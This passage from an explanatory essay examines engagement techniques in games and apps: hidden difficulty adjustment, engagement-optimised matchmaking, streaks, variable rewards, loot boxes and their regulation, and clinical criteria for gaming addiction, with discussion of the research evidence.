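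In live A/B tests, players with adjusted boards played 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds than those with random boards, and spent 4.4% to 9.0% more minutes in the game. The final phase of testing had been running for about four months when EA published. Revenue didn't change by a statistically significant amount, probably because the players the system kept were close to quitting and unlikely to spend. This is good evidence that hidden changes in difficulty cause people to play more, but EA did not report asking players whether they enjoyed the game more.

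In a similar test on the puzzle game with the energy timer, the extra play did bring in money. The game's company gave easier boards to a random group of players who were past level 20 and had played fewer than twenty rounds in the previous week, with the easiest boards going to those who had played least. Ascarza and colleagues analysed about 330,000 players and found that the share returning the next day rose from 29.5% to 32.2%. Players with easier boards were less likely to buy help in any given round, but they played more rounds and were more likely to pay to get through a gate when they reached one. As a result, total spending rose, although the company had expected it to fall.

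### Choosing the opponent

In a game between people, the company can choose who plays whom, though it can't rearrange the board to help one side. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) instead proposed pairing players to keep as many of them as possible playing, which they called engagement-optimised matchmaking.

They began with data from a popular EA game, which showed that the risk of a player stopping for a week depended on her last three results. After two losses and then a win, about 2.7% stopped. After three losses, 5.1% did. Three wins gave 3.7%, and two wins followed by a loss 4.9%. Suppose that Ana has just lost twice, Ben has just won twice, and the system is considering a match between them. Leaving draws aside, the possible results are:

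| Result | Ana's risk of stopping | Ben's risk of stopping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wins | 2.7% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Ben wins | 5.1% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

A win lowers Ana's risk of stopping for a week by 2.4 percentage points but Ben's by only 1.2, so the company gains more if Ana wins. If they are equally skilled, each wins half the time and their two risks add up to an expected 8.2%. If Ana is good enough to win 80% of such matches, the sum falls to about 7.8%, which means about four fewer players stop per thousand such matches, but Ben's own risk rises from 4.3% to nearly 4.7%.

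The full system estimates this sum for every possible pair of waiting players, then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total. Without fixing any results, it would tend to give Ana a weaker opponent after a run of losses, and she might conclude that she was improving.

The table presents each rate as the effect of the results, but the data can't establish that. People who lose three times in a row are probably weaker players on average, and might quit more often anyway. Chen and colleagues' model used other information besides the last three results, such as how often a person played, but it too was trained on past behaviour, and no randomised trial supported it.

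Chen and colleagues tested the system only in a simulation, built from 36.9 million real matches, and counted a player as lost if she stopped for eight hours. The system kept about 0.7% more players per round than skill matching in pools of 200 to 500 players, but 1.2% fewer in pools of 100. The researchers calculate that a 0.7% advantage would compound to 15% over twenty rounds in eight hours. But about 48% of the simulated players stopped after each round, and at that rate only about four in a million would reach a twentieth round. The paper's more lasting contribution is showing that fair matches maximise retention only under particular assumptions about what makes people quit. The researchers also note that a company could replace retention with play time or spending as the goal.

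Researchers are still studying the idea. A June 2026 release from INFORMS, *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing*, describes a study that took account of how each match affects later ones. Xiao Lei, one of the researchers, said that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". Using 5.4 million games from the chess site Lichess, the study's model predicted 4% to 6% more engagement than skill matching would produce.

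### Activision's experiment

In an early 2024 test, Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, loosened skill matching for half the players of Modern Warfare III in North America and left it unchanged for the other half. Players did not know about the test, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). After a month the company sorted players into ten equal groups by skill and compared how many came back within fourteen days.

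Fewer players returned in nine of the ten groups, but more returned in the most skilled group. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024), which reports the test, also found that players in most groups abandoned matches more often and that one-sided matches became more common for everyone. The weakest 20% to 30% of players got fewer kills per minute, while the top 10% got more.

Activision concedes that the fall in returns "may appear small" but argues that it would compound. It predicts that as the weakest players leave, those just above them will become the weakest and start losing more, until even today's best players are average. This is plausible, but a one-month test can't confirm it. Friends in different halves of the experiment could also play together, which makes the comparison less reliable.

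Activision treats the result as evidence about fun as well as retention. It admits that it has "no direct measure for 'fun'", so it infers fun from how long people keep playing, how often they abandon matches, match results and surveys. It has found that the more often people abandon matches, the less fun they report. The surveys give Activision some check on the logs, so its argument isn't merely circular. The direction of the result is also believable, because being beaten badly night after night isn't enjoyable, and people stop playing.

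Still, the paper doesn't report how much fun players in either half of the experiment said they had. Quitting was linked to low enjoyment in past data, but that doesn't guarantee that whatever reduces quitting will increase enjoyment. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes retention as "not a direct measure of enjoyment". A streak, for example, would bring players back without improving any match, and it would still count as a success by Activision's main measure.

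The experiment also suggests that looser matching improved the game for the best tenth of players at the expense of most others. When Activision tried tighter matching, 90% of players abandoned fewer matches, but highly skilled players had a worse time, and the company decided not to adopt it. It may have been protecting its keenest customers, or it may have thought that good players deserve some easy wins. Either way, it was weighing some players' enjoyment against others', not simply minimising the number of people who quit. For this design choice, retention and fun probably moved together within each group of players, but that result doesn't carry over to design techniques that work in other ways.

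### What studios have disclosed since

Treyarch, the Activision studio behind Black Ops 7, then announced in *Beta Takeaways* (2025) that the game would launch with "Open Matchmaking with minimal skill consideration". PC Gamer's *Black Ops 7 will finally ditch aggressive skill-based matchmaking* called this a reversal of the series' direction. Players had complained for years that close skill matching made every match exhausting.

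In July 2026 Activision, citing player data and feedback, replaced the matchmaking in several Black Ops 7 playlists with a system inspired by older games in the series, GamesRadar+ reported in *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better*. The company said the new system had smarter team balancing and kept matches full. Mahmoud pointed out in *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system* that Activision published no detailed specification.

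A month later the official Call of Duty account said players were abandoning fewer matches in every skill group, and that for more than half of players the rate of abandoned matches had dropped by 41%. It said the rate had been over 32% higher under open matchmaking, when many players had rated matches "Not Fun". Those ratings are closer to a measure of enjoyment than anything in the 2024 results. But the new matchmaking arrived in the same week as new maps, modes and events, so novelty could explain some of the improvement. GamesRadar+ reports that players disputed the figures and still asked for open matchmaking.

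Modern Warfare 4 followed in October 2026 with skill matching in place. Highton (2026) reports in *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?* that players who ran their own tests concluded that the "Popular Modes" playlists use looser matching and keep lobbies together between matches, which the studio hadn't advertised. Highton had first reported that the game had no open matchmaking. Activision's published list of matchmaking factors includes skill, connection quality and waiting time, but no prediction of who will quit. Outsiders can check that list only by running tests like those players did.

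### A week away

One way to separate features that improve play from those that penalise absence is to ask what a player loses by taking a week off. She loses nothing if the game has only become better at choosing opponents. But she loses any streak she had, and misses seven daily login rewards, a week of the battle pass she paid for, and perhaps an event. Her team may also have had to replace her.

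The energy timer does surprisingly well on the test of whether a device punishes absence, because a player who has been away returns to refilled lives and an open gate. It penalises continued play instead, and the company charges money to lift the penalty. Difficulty adjustment also passes, and in the trial that Ascarza and colleagues analysed, people who had played less even got easier boards. But some of those people had presumably decided to cut down, and the company was working against that decision by making the game more tempting without telling them, even though it wasn't punishing their absence.

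Designers can reasonably defend the devices that fail the test by arguing that people often want a penalty for staying away. Someone might book a weekly run with a friend partly because she would be ashamed not to turn up. A streak can motivate a Spanish learner in the same way, if she chose it to make herself practise.

The reply is right only about streaks whose count tracks the user's goal. Two minutes of practice a day is better than none, but if a tap is enough to keep the count going, a learner can reach day 300 with very little Spanish. The penalty can also be far out of proportion to the lapse. If she goes hiking for a week without a signal, her count drops to zero even though she has forgotten almost no Spanish. A runner with a sore knee has a worse problem, because resting would help her running but end her streak.

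A designer who wanted the streak to help the learner could count lessons instead of visits, let her set a target of five days a week, and pause the count while she is ill or on holiday. The designer could also leave the counter off until she asks for it, then check after a month whether she still wants it. Some of these changes would probably reduce daily visits, since a learner who opens the app for two minutes only to stop worrying about her streak would switch the counter off.

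## Variable rewards and loot boxes

A reward is variable when the user can't predict its timing or size. The next video in a feed may be dull or wonderful, and a loot box may hold a rare costume or something the player already owns. Critics worry more about these rewards than about predictable ones such as streaks, where the count goes up by one when the learner opens the app. The idea that variable rewards keep people going comes largely from experiments on pigeons.

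### What the pigeons did

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner recorded how hungry pigeons pecked at a disc when grain arrived under different rules, or schedules. On a ratio schedule, the bird gets grain after a certain number of pecks. On an interval schedule, it gets grain for the first peck after a certain time has passed. The number of pecks or the length of time can be fixed or can vary around an average.

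| Schedule | Example of the rule | Typical response | Rough equivalent in an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 50th peck pays | A pause after each reward, then a fast run to the next | A prize for every ten matches |
| Variable ratio | One peck in 50 pays on average | Fast, steady pecking with little pausing | Opening loot boxes |
| Fixed interval | The first peck after five minutes pays | Few pecks after a reward, then more as the time approaches | Waiting for an energy timer to refill |
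| Variable interval | The first peck after an unpredictable wait pays | Steady pecking at a moderate rate | Checking for messages |

The pause after a reward on a fixed-ratio schedule resembles a stopping cue. A player who has just won a prize for ten matches knows the next one is ten matches away, so this is a good time to leave. On a variable-ratio schedule, the next try may bring a reward, so no time is better for leaving than any other. Checking for messages fits neither schedule, because checking twice as often doesn't make friends write more.

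Animals trained on variable schedules also tend to keep responding for longer after the rewards stop, possibly in part because they can't easily tell that the rewards have stopped. A single failure suggests a change if every earlier try was rewarded, but if each try has a one in ten chance of a reward, twenty in a row will fail about 12% of the time by luck alone.

But these were hungry birds in a box with nothing else to do. Human volunteers don't reliably show all the same patterns, partly because they form theories about the rule and act on them.

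### Surprise and dopamine

A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. A certain reward of 1 point and a one-in-ten chance of 10 points are both worth 1 point on average, so a player who has learned the odds expects 1 point from either. The certain reward produces an error of zero every time. The gamble produces an error of +9 when she wins and −1 when she doesn't, however long she plays.

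In the simplest models of learning, each error moves the expectation a little:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

With a learning rate of 0.1, a win raises her expectation from 1 to 1.9, and each failure afterwards lowers it by a tenth. But the errors cancel out over time (one +9 for every nine −1s), so under this model she has no reason to value the gamble above the guaranteed point. One possible explanation for preferring the gamble is that people learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones. If her learning rate is 0.2 after wins and 0.1 after failures, her expectation hovers around 1.8, nearly double what the gamble is worth.

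Experiments on monkeys linked dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to communicate, to unexpected rewards. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described dopamine neurons that fired when a monkey got juice it didn't expect. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dipped. This pattern looks very much like a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and later work has broadly supported that interpretation.

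The phrase "dopamine hit" goes well beyond this. It suggests a dose of pleasure, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine still showed signs of enjoying sugar, though such rats don't get food for themselves. Dopamine seems to have more to do with learning and wanting than with pleasure. The phrase also makes an ordinary process sound like a drug, though an unexpected compliment presumably produces a prediction error too. A like that the user fully expects should produce hardly any error.

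Evidence on social media itself is thinner. *Not Feeling It*, a 2026 paper on anhedonia (the loss of pleasure), reports that brain scans show likes activating reward circuits, including the ventral striatum. Such scans typically track blood flow, not dopamine. The paper adds that researchers still need to test whether problematic social media use is associated with anhedonia, as people assume when they talk about "fried" reward systems.

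### Do likes work like grain?

The best-known test of these ideas on real users is *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021), which analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums about fashion and gardening. The study treated posting like an animal pressing a lever for food, with likes as the food. Animals respond faster when rewards come at a higher rate, because each delay then means more missed reward. If people behave the same way, they should post again sooner when they have been getting more likes.

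In the model, each user weighs the effort of posting in quick succession against the likes she misses by waiting. After each post, she compares the likes she received with what she expected, allowing for effort, and adjusts how long she waits before posting again. The model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes made no difference. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, the gap before her next post was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter.

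Likes and posting could rise together for other reasons, such as someone taking good photographs on holiday, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 176 people to post memes for 25 minutes on an imitation social network. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People took 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

This is decent evidence that approval makes people post sooner. Lindström and colleagues say it gives credence to the popular picture of social media as "a Skinner Box for the modern human". But the experiment changed how many likes people got between the two halves of the session, not how randomly the number varied, so it can't show that variable likes hold people better than steady ones would. The researchers also say that their data don't directly address whether intense use is addictive. And because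 the evidence is about posting, it may not apply to the late-night watcher, who doesn't post.

Later work has narrowed the finding. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, reanalysed Instagram data and found that likes sped up posting mainly among people who posted rarely. They then tracked 121 Facebook users for a week, with assistants counting reactions about every fifteen minutes. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a well-received post, while people with strong habits kept the same pace however their posts were received. Yet people with strong habits rated other people's feedback as at least as important as people with weak habits did.

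In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) combined reward learning with habit, meaning that people repeat their recent pace of posting regardless of likes. They fitted the model to 2,696 Twitter users. It described posting better than reward learning or habit alone, and better than Lindström's model. More frequent posters relied more on habit. The team also tested whether people learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones, which would make a gamble attractive. A model with this feature performed best in the first sample, but a simpler one did better in the second, larger sample, so they concluded that there was little evidence of this difference. They found no link between how people learned from likes and how happy they said they were.

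Teenagers may respond more strongly than adults to social media feedback. Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, fitted the 2021 model to 16,613 Instagram users and estimated that adolescents' learning rate was 44% higher than adults'. But individuals vary so much that in a random pair of one teenager and one adult, the teenager would be the more sensitive only about 52% of the time. In their experiment with 194 people, a sudden drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. The paper reports no difference in how quickly people posted, but the statistic it gives tests whether the two age groups reacted differently, so this isn't a clear failure to replicate the 2021 result.

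Responding to approval isn't necessarily bad either. In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024) compared Reddit users who had received positive feedback with similar users who hadn't. The first group made about 2% more posts per day, their posts scored higher, and moderators removed fewer of them.

If heavy users in general resemble Anderson and Wood's habitual posters, then once use is heavy, rewards may matter less than the cues that prompt it. That would count against explaining heavy use by variable rewards alone. However, none of these studies measured scrolling, and a person might scroll for surprises but post out of habit.

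### Fishing also pays out at random

Critics who call feeds addictive need to point to something besides variable rewards, because many ordinary pastimes have them too. Anglers don't know when a fish will bite, football supporters sit through goalless draws, and a novel would be bad if readers could predict every page. If variable rewards were enough to make something addictive, the word would cover much of what people enjoy most and would be too broad to be useful.

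Speed may partly explain why some variable rewards are more worrying than others. An angler may wait an hour between bites, while someone watching fifteen-second videos for two hours sees 480 of them, each a new chance of something good. Gambling researchers have long treated speed as a risk in its own right, which is part of why slot machines worry them more than weekly lotteries do.

Critics also point out that a recommender system learns from every video a viewer finishes or skips, whereas a lake doesn't adapt to the angler. This separates feeds from fishing, but it fits badly with the slot-machine comparison. A system that predicts a viewer's taste well shows her fewer videos she dislikes, which makes the feed less of a gamble. Kuaishou's engineers reward their model for videos that people watch for unusually long, and nothing in their published formulas rewards it for showing videos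 people don't like. Much of the randomness in a feed probably comes from failed predictions. Personalisation may keep people watching simply by giving them more of what they like.

Another reply is that infinite scroll lacks stopping cues, whereas a match ends after ninety minutes and a novel ends on its last page. Thriller writers also try to keep people going, by ending chapters on cliffhangers for much the same purpose, and nobody proposes to regulate them. Still, this reply is the easiest to check, because a company can restore stopping points and see what happens, as trials with autoplay and infinite scroll have done.

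All three are matters of degree, and a product can have all of them without harming a particular user. The forty-hour player may well get fast, unpredictable matches against opponents that software picked for him, and he is happy with his evenings. Speed and a lack of breaks make people more likely to go on for longer than they meant to, but they don't show that a particular user has done so.

### Paying for the chance

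A paid loot box is a harder case, because the company sets the odds and charges for each try. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the sword a player wants. Getting it takes 100 boxes on average, or $200. But 37% of players who buy 100 boxes will still have no sword, as will 13% of those who buy 200 and 5% of those who spend $600 on 300. Past failures don't improve a player's chances, unless the game guarantees the sword after a set number of tries, as some do.

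Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 adult gamers recruited through Reddit. They asked how much people spent on loot boxes each month and gave them a standard questionnaire on problem gambling, meaning gambling so extreme that it damages a person's private, family or working life. People with no gambling problem spent an average of around $5 a month on loot boxes, and problem gamblers around $30. Gambling severity accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot box spending but only 0.4% of the variation in other in-game spending. This suggests that the link has something to do with chance, not just with problem gamblers spending more freely.

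The participants had volunteered for a survey that they knew was about loot boxes and gambling, and only 104 of them were problem gamblers. For *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019), Zendle and Cairns therefore gave a survey to 1,172 gamers who didn't know its aim, and found a link of almost the same size. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) found a link about twice as strong among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18. A meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling, which is modest but consistent with the earlier surveys.

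*Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People* (Wardle and Zendle, 2021) is based on a survey of 3,549 people aged 16 to 24, weighted to match the British population. About 12% had bought loot boxes with their own money in the past year, and 16.9% of those buyers were problem gamblers, according to the review *Loot box engagement*. In the whole sample, 3.7% were problem gamblers, which implies a rate of about 2% among people who hadn't bought loot boxes.

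Researchers agree that loot box use and problem gambling are linked, but disagree about why. Loot boxes might teach people to gamble, people who already gamble too much might be attracted to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsivity might lead to both. Wardle and Zendle still found the link after adjusting for impulsivity, so impulsivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Surveys taken at a single point in time can't do much more to identify the cause. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, a 2023 survey of 1,495 buyers, linked risky loot box use to distress and lower wellbeing as well as problem gambling, but this may be because unhappy people buy loot boxes to distract themselves.

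Studies that follow people over time are more useful here. Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, surveyed young adults twice, six months apart. Non-gamblers who had spent more on loot boxes at the first survey were more likely to have started gambling by the second. This is consistent with loot boxes being a gateway to gambling but doesn't prove it, since someone with a growing taste for risk might try loot boxes first because they are easier to get.

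Zendle and Cairns argue that loot boxes may deserve regulation whether they cause gambling problems or let companies profit from existing ones. That seems right, but the remedy would depend on which is true. If loot boxes lead to gambling problems, that would be a reason to keep young people away from them. If they mainly attract existing problem gamblers, a spending limit for adults might do more good than an age limit.

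In *Secondary analysis of loot box data*, Close and colleagues (2021) analysed survey answers from 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5%, who spent over $100 a month, supplied about half of the revenue. Spending rose with the severity of people's gambling problems but had little to do with their income, which is evidence against the industry's picture of its biggest spenders, or "whales", as rich people enjoying a hobby. In a report for the charity GambleAware, members of the same team put the share of problem gamblers among these top spenders at about a third. People reported their own spending, and the samples weren't representative, so the exact shares are uncertain. On these figures, most top spenders are not problem gamblers and some can presumably afford what they spend, but buyers who have spent their rent money on loot boxes are not rare exceptions in that group.

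### When is it gambling?

Gambling laws generally define gambling as having a stake, an outcome that depends on chance, and a prize. A paid loot box has the first two. According to Zendle and Cairns, regulators disagreed in 2018 about the third. France's online gambling authority held that loot boxes weren't gambling because their contents had no financial value. The Dutch regulator counted them as gambling only if players could turn the contents into money, and Belgium's counted any loot box that players could buy with real money. The ESRB, the American ratings body, compared loot boxes to baseball cards because the buyer always gets something. That argument is weak by itself, because a scratch card that always paid at least a penny would still be gambling.

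The Dutch position narrowed in 2022, when the country's highest administrative court overturned a penalty against EA over the player packs in its FIFA football games. The court reasoned that the packs were part of a larger game of skill.

Belgium kept its ban, but enforcement was poor. *Breaking Ban* (2023), by the legal scholar Leon Xiao, found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still made money from randomised items. Some large publishers had complied by withdrawing games or no longer selling packs, and they lost sales as a result. Parents who relied on the ban to keep loot boxes out of their children's games would have been wrong about most of the popular ones.

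American regulators have treated loot boxes as a consumer protection issue, which avoids having to decide whether they are gambling. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind Genshin Impact, a role-playing game in which players pay for random draws of characters. The commission alleged that the company had misled players about the odds and cost of winning rare prizes, and had unlawfully collected children's data. Under the settlement, the company may not sell loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. It must also publish odds and exchange rates for its virtual currencies, and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money.

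Elsewhere, governments and ratings bodies have mostly based their loot box rules on players' age. Since September 2024, Australia has rated new games with paid loot boxes at least M, which advises but doesn't require players to be 15 or older. Brazil went further with a 2025 law that bars loot boxes from games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. Since June 2026, PEGI, the European ratings system, has given games that sell random items a rating of 16 or above. Petrov (2026) notes in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that this raised the rating of the football game EA Sports FC from 3.

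### The European proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would set common rules across the European Union. The European Parliament had already called for a ban on loot boxes for minors, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*, and Spain had asked for limits on loot boxes and pay-to-win, as reported in Agence Europe's *Spain wants “clear safeguards” for minors in future Digital Fairness Act*. The proposal avoids the question of whether loot boxes are gambling by regulating "paid-for variable reward systems", which also include prize wheels and card packs. The category covers systems where the player pays and the reward varies, regardless of what the prize is worth.

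Games could not sell such rewards to players under 18. They also could not sell minors advantages over other players ("pay-to-win") or ways past obstacles ("pay-to-progress"). The pay-to-progress ban would cover the puzzle game that charged a dollar to open a gate. Paid virtual currencies would be off for minors until a parent agreed to them. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to show the odds and offer a way to switch the boxes off. A separate article would let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use.

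Games would also have to show every player the real-money value of anything priced in virtual currency, without counting bulk discounts. If 500 coins cost €5 and a bundle of 1,200 costs €10, the game would presumably have to list a 1,000-coin hat at €10, not at the bundle rate of €8.33.

The research on loot boxes offers little support for the ban on pay-to-win, because Zendle and Cairns found only a very weak link between problem gambling and spending on items without a random element. That ban needs a different justification, such as the pressure on a child who keeps losing to classmates who have paid. Some campaigners treat loot boxes and pay-to-win alike. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC called for a ban on paid loot boxes and pay-to-win for everyone and described both as "a gateway from gaming to gambling". Studies have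 not established this even for loot boxes.

Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026). They say it would leave players with fewer games and undermine protections that already work, such as age ratings, parental controls and spending tools. A year earlier, Ilkka Paananen, who runs the Finnish games company Supercell, had warned that tighter rules on in-game currencies could deal European games businesses "a critical blow" (Mobilegamer.biz, *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes*, 2026). Free-to-play games rely on these sales, so they could lose revenue. But if much of the lost revenue comes from people with gambling problems, cutting that part is one of the rule's purposes.

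Germany's industry association objects that the draft treats 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike. This is a fair point about growing up in general, but it is less persuasive for loot boxes, because Zendle and colleagues found an unusually strong link between loot boxes and problem gambling among 16- to 18-year-olds, who are also more likely than small children to have their own money.

The most practical dispute is over which games count as aimed at minors. The draft allows age ratings as evidence, and the trade bodies take this to mean that every game rated below 18 would count. Petrov points out that selling loot boxes now gives a game a PEGI rating of at least 16, which on the industry's reading would place it among the games that may not sell them. A publisher that wanted to keep its card packs would then need a rating of 18, and would still have to refuse any customer it knew to be younger.

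Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that the proposal contains no exemption for gambling and that the European Lotteries association wants one.

Parliament and the member states can still change the proposed rules, which would apply only twelve months after the final law came into force. Enforcement could be stronger than in Belgium. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission chose a directly applicable regulation largely so that it could pursue big cross-border cases itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

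An adult who buys loot boxes would get the published odds and the option to turn loot boxes off. The odds might help him if he has misjudged his chances, but he may know them and still believe his luck is about to turn. The off switch would work only if he used it when he wasn't tempted and couldn't reverse it when he was. A rule that requires only a simple way to turn loot boxes off doesn't specify how hard it should be to turn them back on.

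## Habit, compulsion and addiction as distinct states

Some loot box buyers may need only a setting that turns off the offers. A player who buys a box after each match because the offer pops up will probably buy fewer once it stops appearing. But someone who has already tried and failed to quit three times this month may well turn the offers back on. Both players could describe themselves as hooked, so that description doesn't show whether a player has tried to stop and failed.

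### Telling the states apart

One sign of a habit is that it depends more on the cue than on the reward. In a 2011 experiment, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, even though they didn't like it. In a meeting room, away from the usual cues, they ate less of the stale popcorn. If someone scrolls in bed because the phone charges beside the pillow, moving the charger to the kitchen may end the scrolling without much struggle.

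Someone who uses her phone out of habit puts it down once she realises what she is doing and would rather sleep, while a compulsive user realises it, wants to stop, and carries on. Carrying on despite harm isn't always compulsive, though. Most people wouldn't call a boxer's training compulsive, for example, because he has weighed the damage and accepted it.

Addiction, in the clinical sense, also requires that the loss of control persist and cause harm. A student who loses a weekend to a new game and fails an exam on Monday has been harmed, but she lost control only for a weekend. If she has spent a year trying to cut down and has dropped out of her course because she couldn't, a clinician would consider addiction.

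These states overlap, since people with addictions also have plenty of habits. And most habits never become anything worse.

### What the two manuals require

*6C51 Gaming disorder* (2026), an entry in ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, lists three features. The player has impaired control over gaming, such as when to start or stop; gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities; and continues, or plays even more, despite negative consequences. The pattern must also result in marked distress or significant impairment. Clinicians generally look for a pattern lasting twelve months, though six can be enough in severe cases, according to the research review *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians shouldn't diagnose anyone from frequent play alone.

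The American Psychiatric Association was more cautious. In 2013 its manual, DSM-5, listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, which means that it is a proposal and not yet an official diagnosis. A person must meet at least five of nine criteria within twelve months. The forty-hour player might do so like this:

| DSM-5 criterion | The forty-hour player | Counterpart in ICD-11 |
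|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with games | Yes: he plans the evening's session on the bus | None |
| Withdrawal symptoms | Yes: he is irritable when the servers are down | None |
| Tolerance (needing to play more) | Yes: an hour no longer satisfies him | None |
| Failed attempts to cut down | No: he has never wanted to | Impaired control |
| Loss of interest in other activities | No: he still enjoys seeing his friends | Increasing priority |
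| Continuing despite problems | No: he has no serious problems from it | Continuing despite consequences |
| Deceiving others about the amount | Yes: he tells his mother it's twenty hours | None |
| Playing to relieve a bad mood | Yes: he plays to unwind after a hard day | None |
| Risking or losing a relationship, job or schooling | No | Impairment |

He meets five criteria without having lost anything. The DSM-5 definition requires clinically significant impairment or distress, so a careful psychiatrist wouldn't diagnose him. But under that definition, meeting five criteria indicates such impairment or distress, and a survey that only tallies answers would classify him as having the disorder. None of his five criteria has a direct counterpart in ICD-11.

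The threshold also groups together very different people. There are 256 ways to meet five or more of nine criteria, and two people who qualify may share only one criterion.

Neither manual lists a disorder of social media use, but ICD-11 has a residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that problematic social media use may belong there. A clinician could use that category for a patient whose social media use was seriously harming her life. But it has no agreed list of symptoms for social media use, so clinicians could reasonably disagree about who qualifies.

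### When keen players look ill

In the absence of official criteria, researchers have often built social media questionnaires on the components model of Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University. It has six components:

- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to get a buzz or to escape.
- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it for the same effect.
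- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when unable to do it.
- Conflict: it clashes with relationships, other activities or the person's own wishes.
- Relapse: the person returns to the old pattern after trying to stop.

In the components model of addiction, a behaviour counts as an addiction only if all six components are present. Griffiths (2019), in *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'*, repeats a rule of thumb from his original 2005 paper, that "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it".

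The psychologist John Charlton had worried since the late 1990s that researchers who borrowed criteria from gambling were mistaking enthusiasm for addiction. To examine this, Charlton and Danforth (2007) surveyed 442 players of an online role-playing game for *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*. The University of Bolton's *Refining criteria for computer-related addictions* identifies the game as Asheron's Call. They used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to go together. Questions about conflict, withdrawal, relapse and "behavioural salience" (the game crowding out other activities) formed one group, which they called addiction. Questions about euphoria, tolerance and "cognitive salience" (thinking about the game a lot) formed another, which they called engagement.

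Charlton and Danforth therefore treat the addiction group as core criteria and the engagement group as peripheral ones, which keen but healthy players also meet. They inferred that people meet the peripheral criteria before the core ones from how many players endorsed each criterion. This order is plausible, but they didn't follow players over time to check it. Players who met the core criteria also played significantly more hours a week than those who met only the peripheral ones, so playing time helps somewhat to distinguish the two groups.

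Later research supports the distinction. In one sample that Musetti and colleagues describe, 77.3% of regular gamers met the criterion of cognitive salience, which makes it nearly useless for finding the few who are in trouble. Musetti's earlier work identified "passionate" gamers, who played for more than four hours a day but had few psychological problems, and "preoccupied" gamers, who didn't play excessively but had high levels of anxiety and depression.

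Griffiths replies that his components are not peripheral if researchers apply them as he defined them. His definition of salience includes cravings and a deterioration in social behaviour, which are much more serious than thinking about a game when not playing it. He blames questionnaires that leave out these negative aspects. This is a fair defence of his theory, but it means accepting that many of the questionnaires based on it have the fault that Charlton and Danforth identified.

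Others wanted explicit exclusions. Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors*, proposed that clinicians should not call a behaviour an addiction in four situations:

- an underlying disorder, such as depression, explains it better;
- the person has willingly chosen a potentially harmful activity, such as high-level sport;
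- it is a long period of intense involvement that causes no significant impairment or distress;
- it is a way of coping.

Griffiths objected that few alcoholics would count as addicted under these rules, because people choose their first drinks willingly and many drink to cope or because they are depressed. He seems right about coping, since a person can start drinking to dull her grief and still be unable to stop two years later. But he rejected only three of the four exclusions, and his own rule of thumb implies the other, which covers intense involvement that does no damage. So neither side would call the forty-hour player addicted. They disagree about people who are plainly suffering and whose gaming may be a symptom of something else.

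### The fight over the WHO diagnosis

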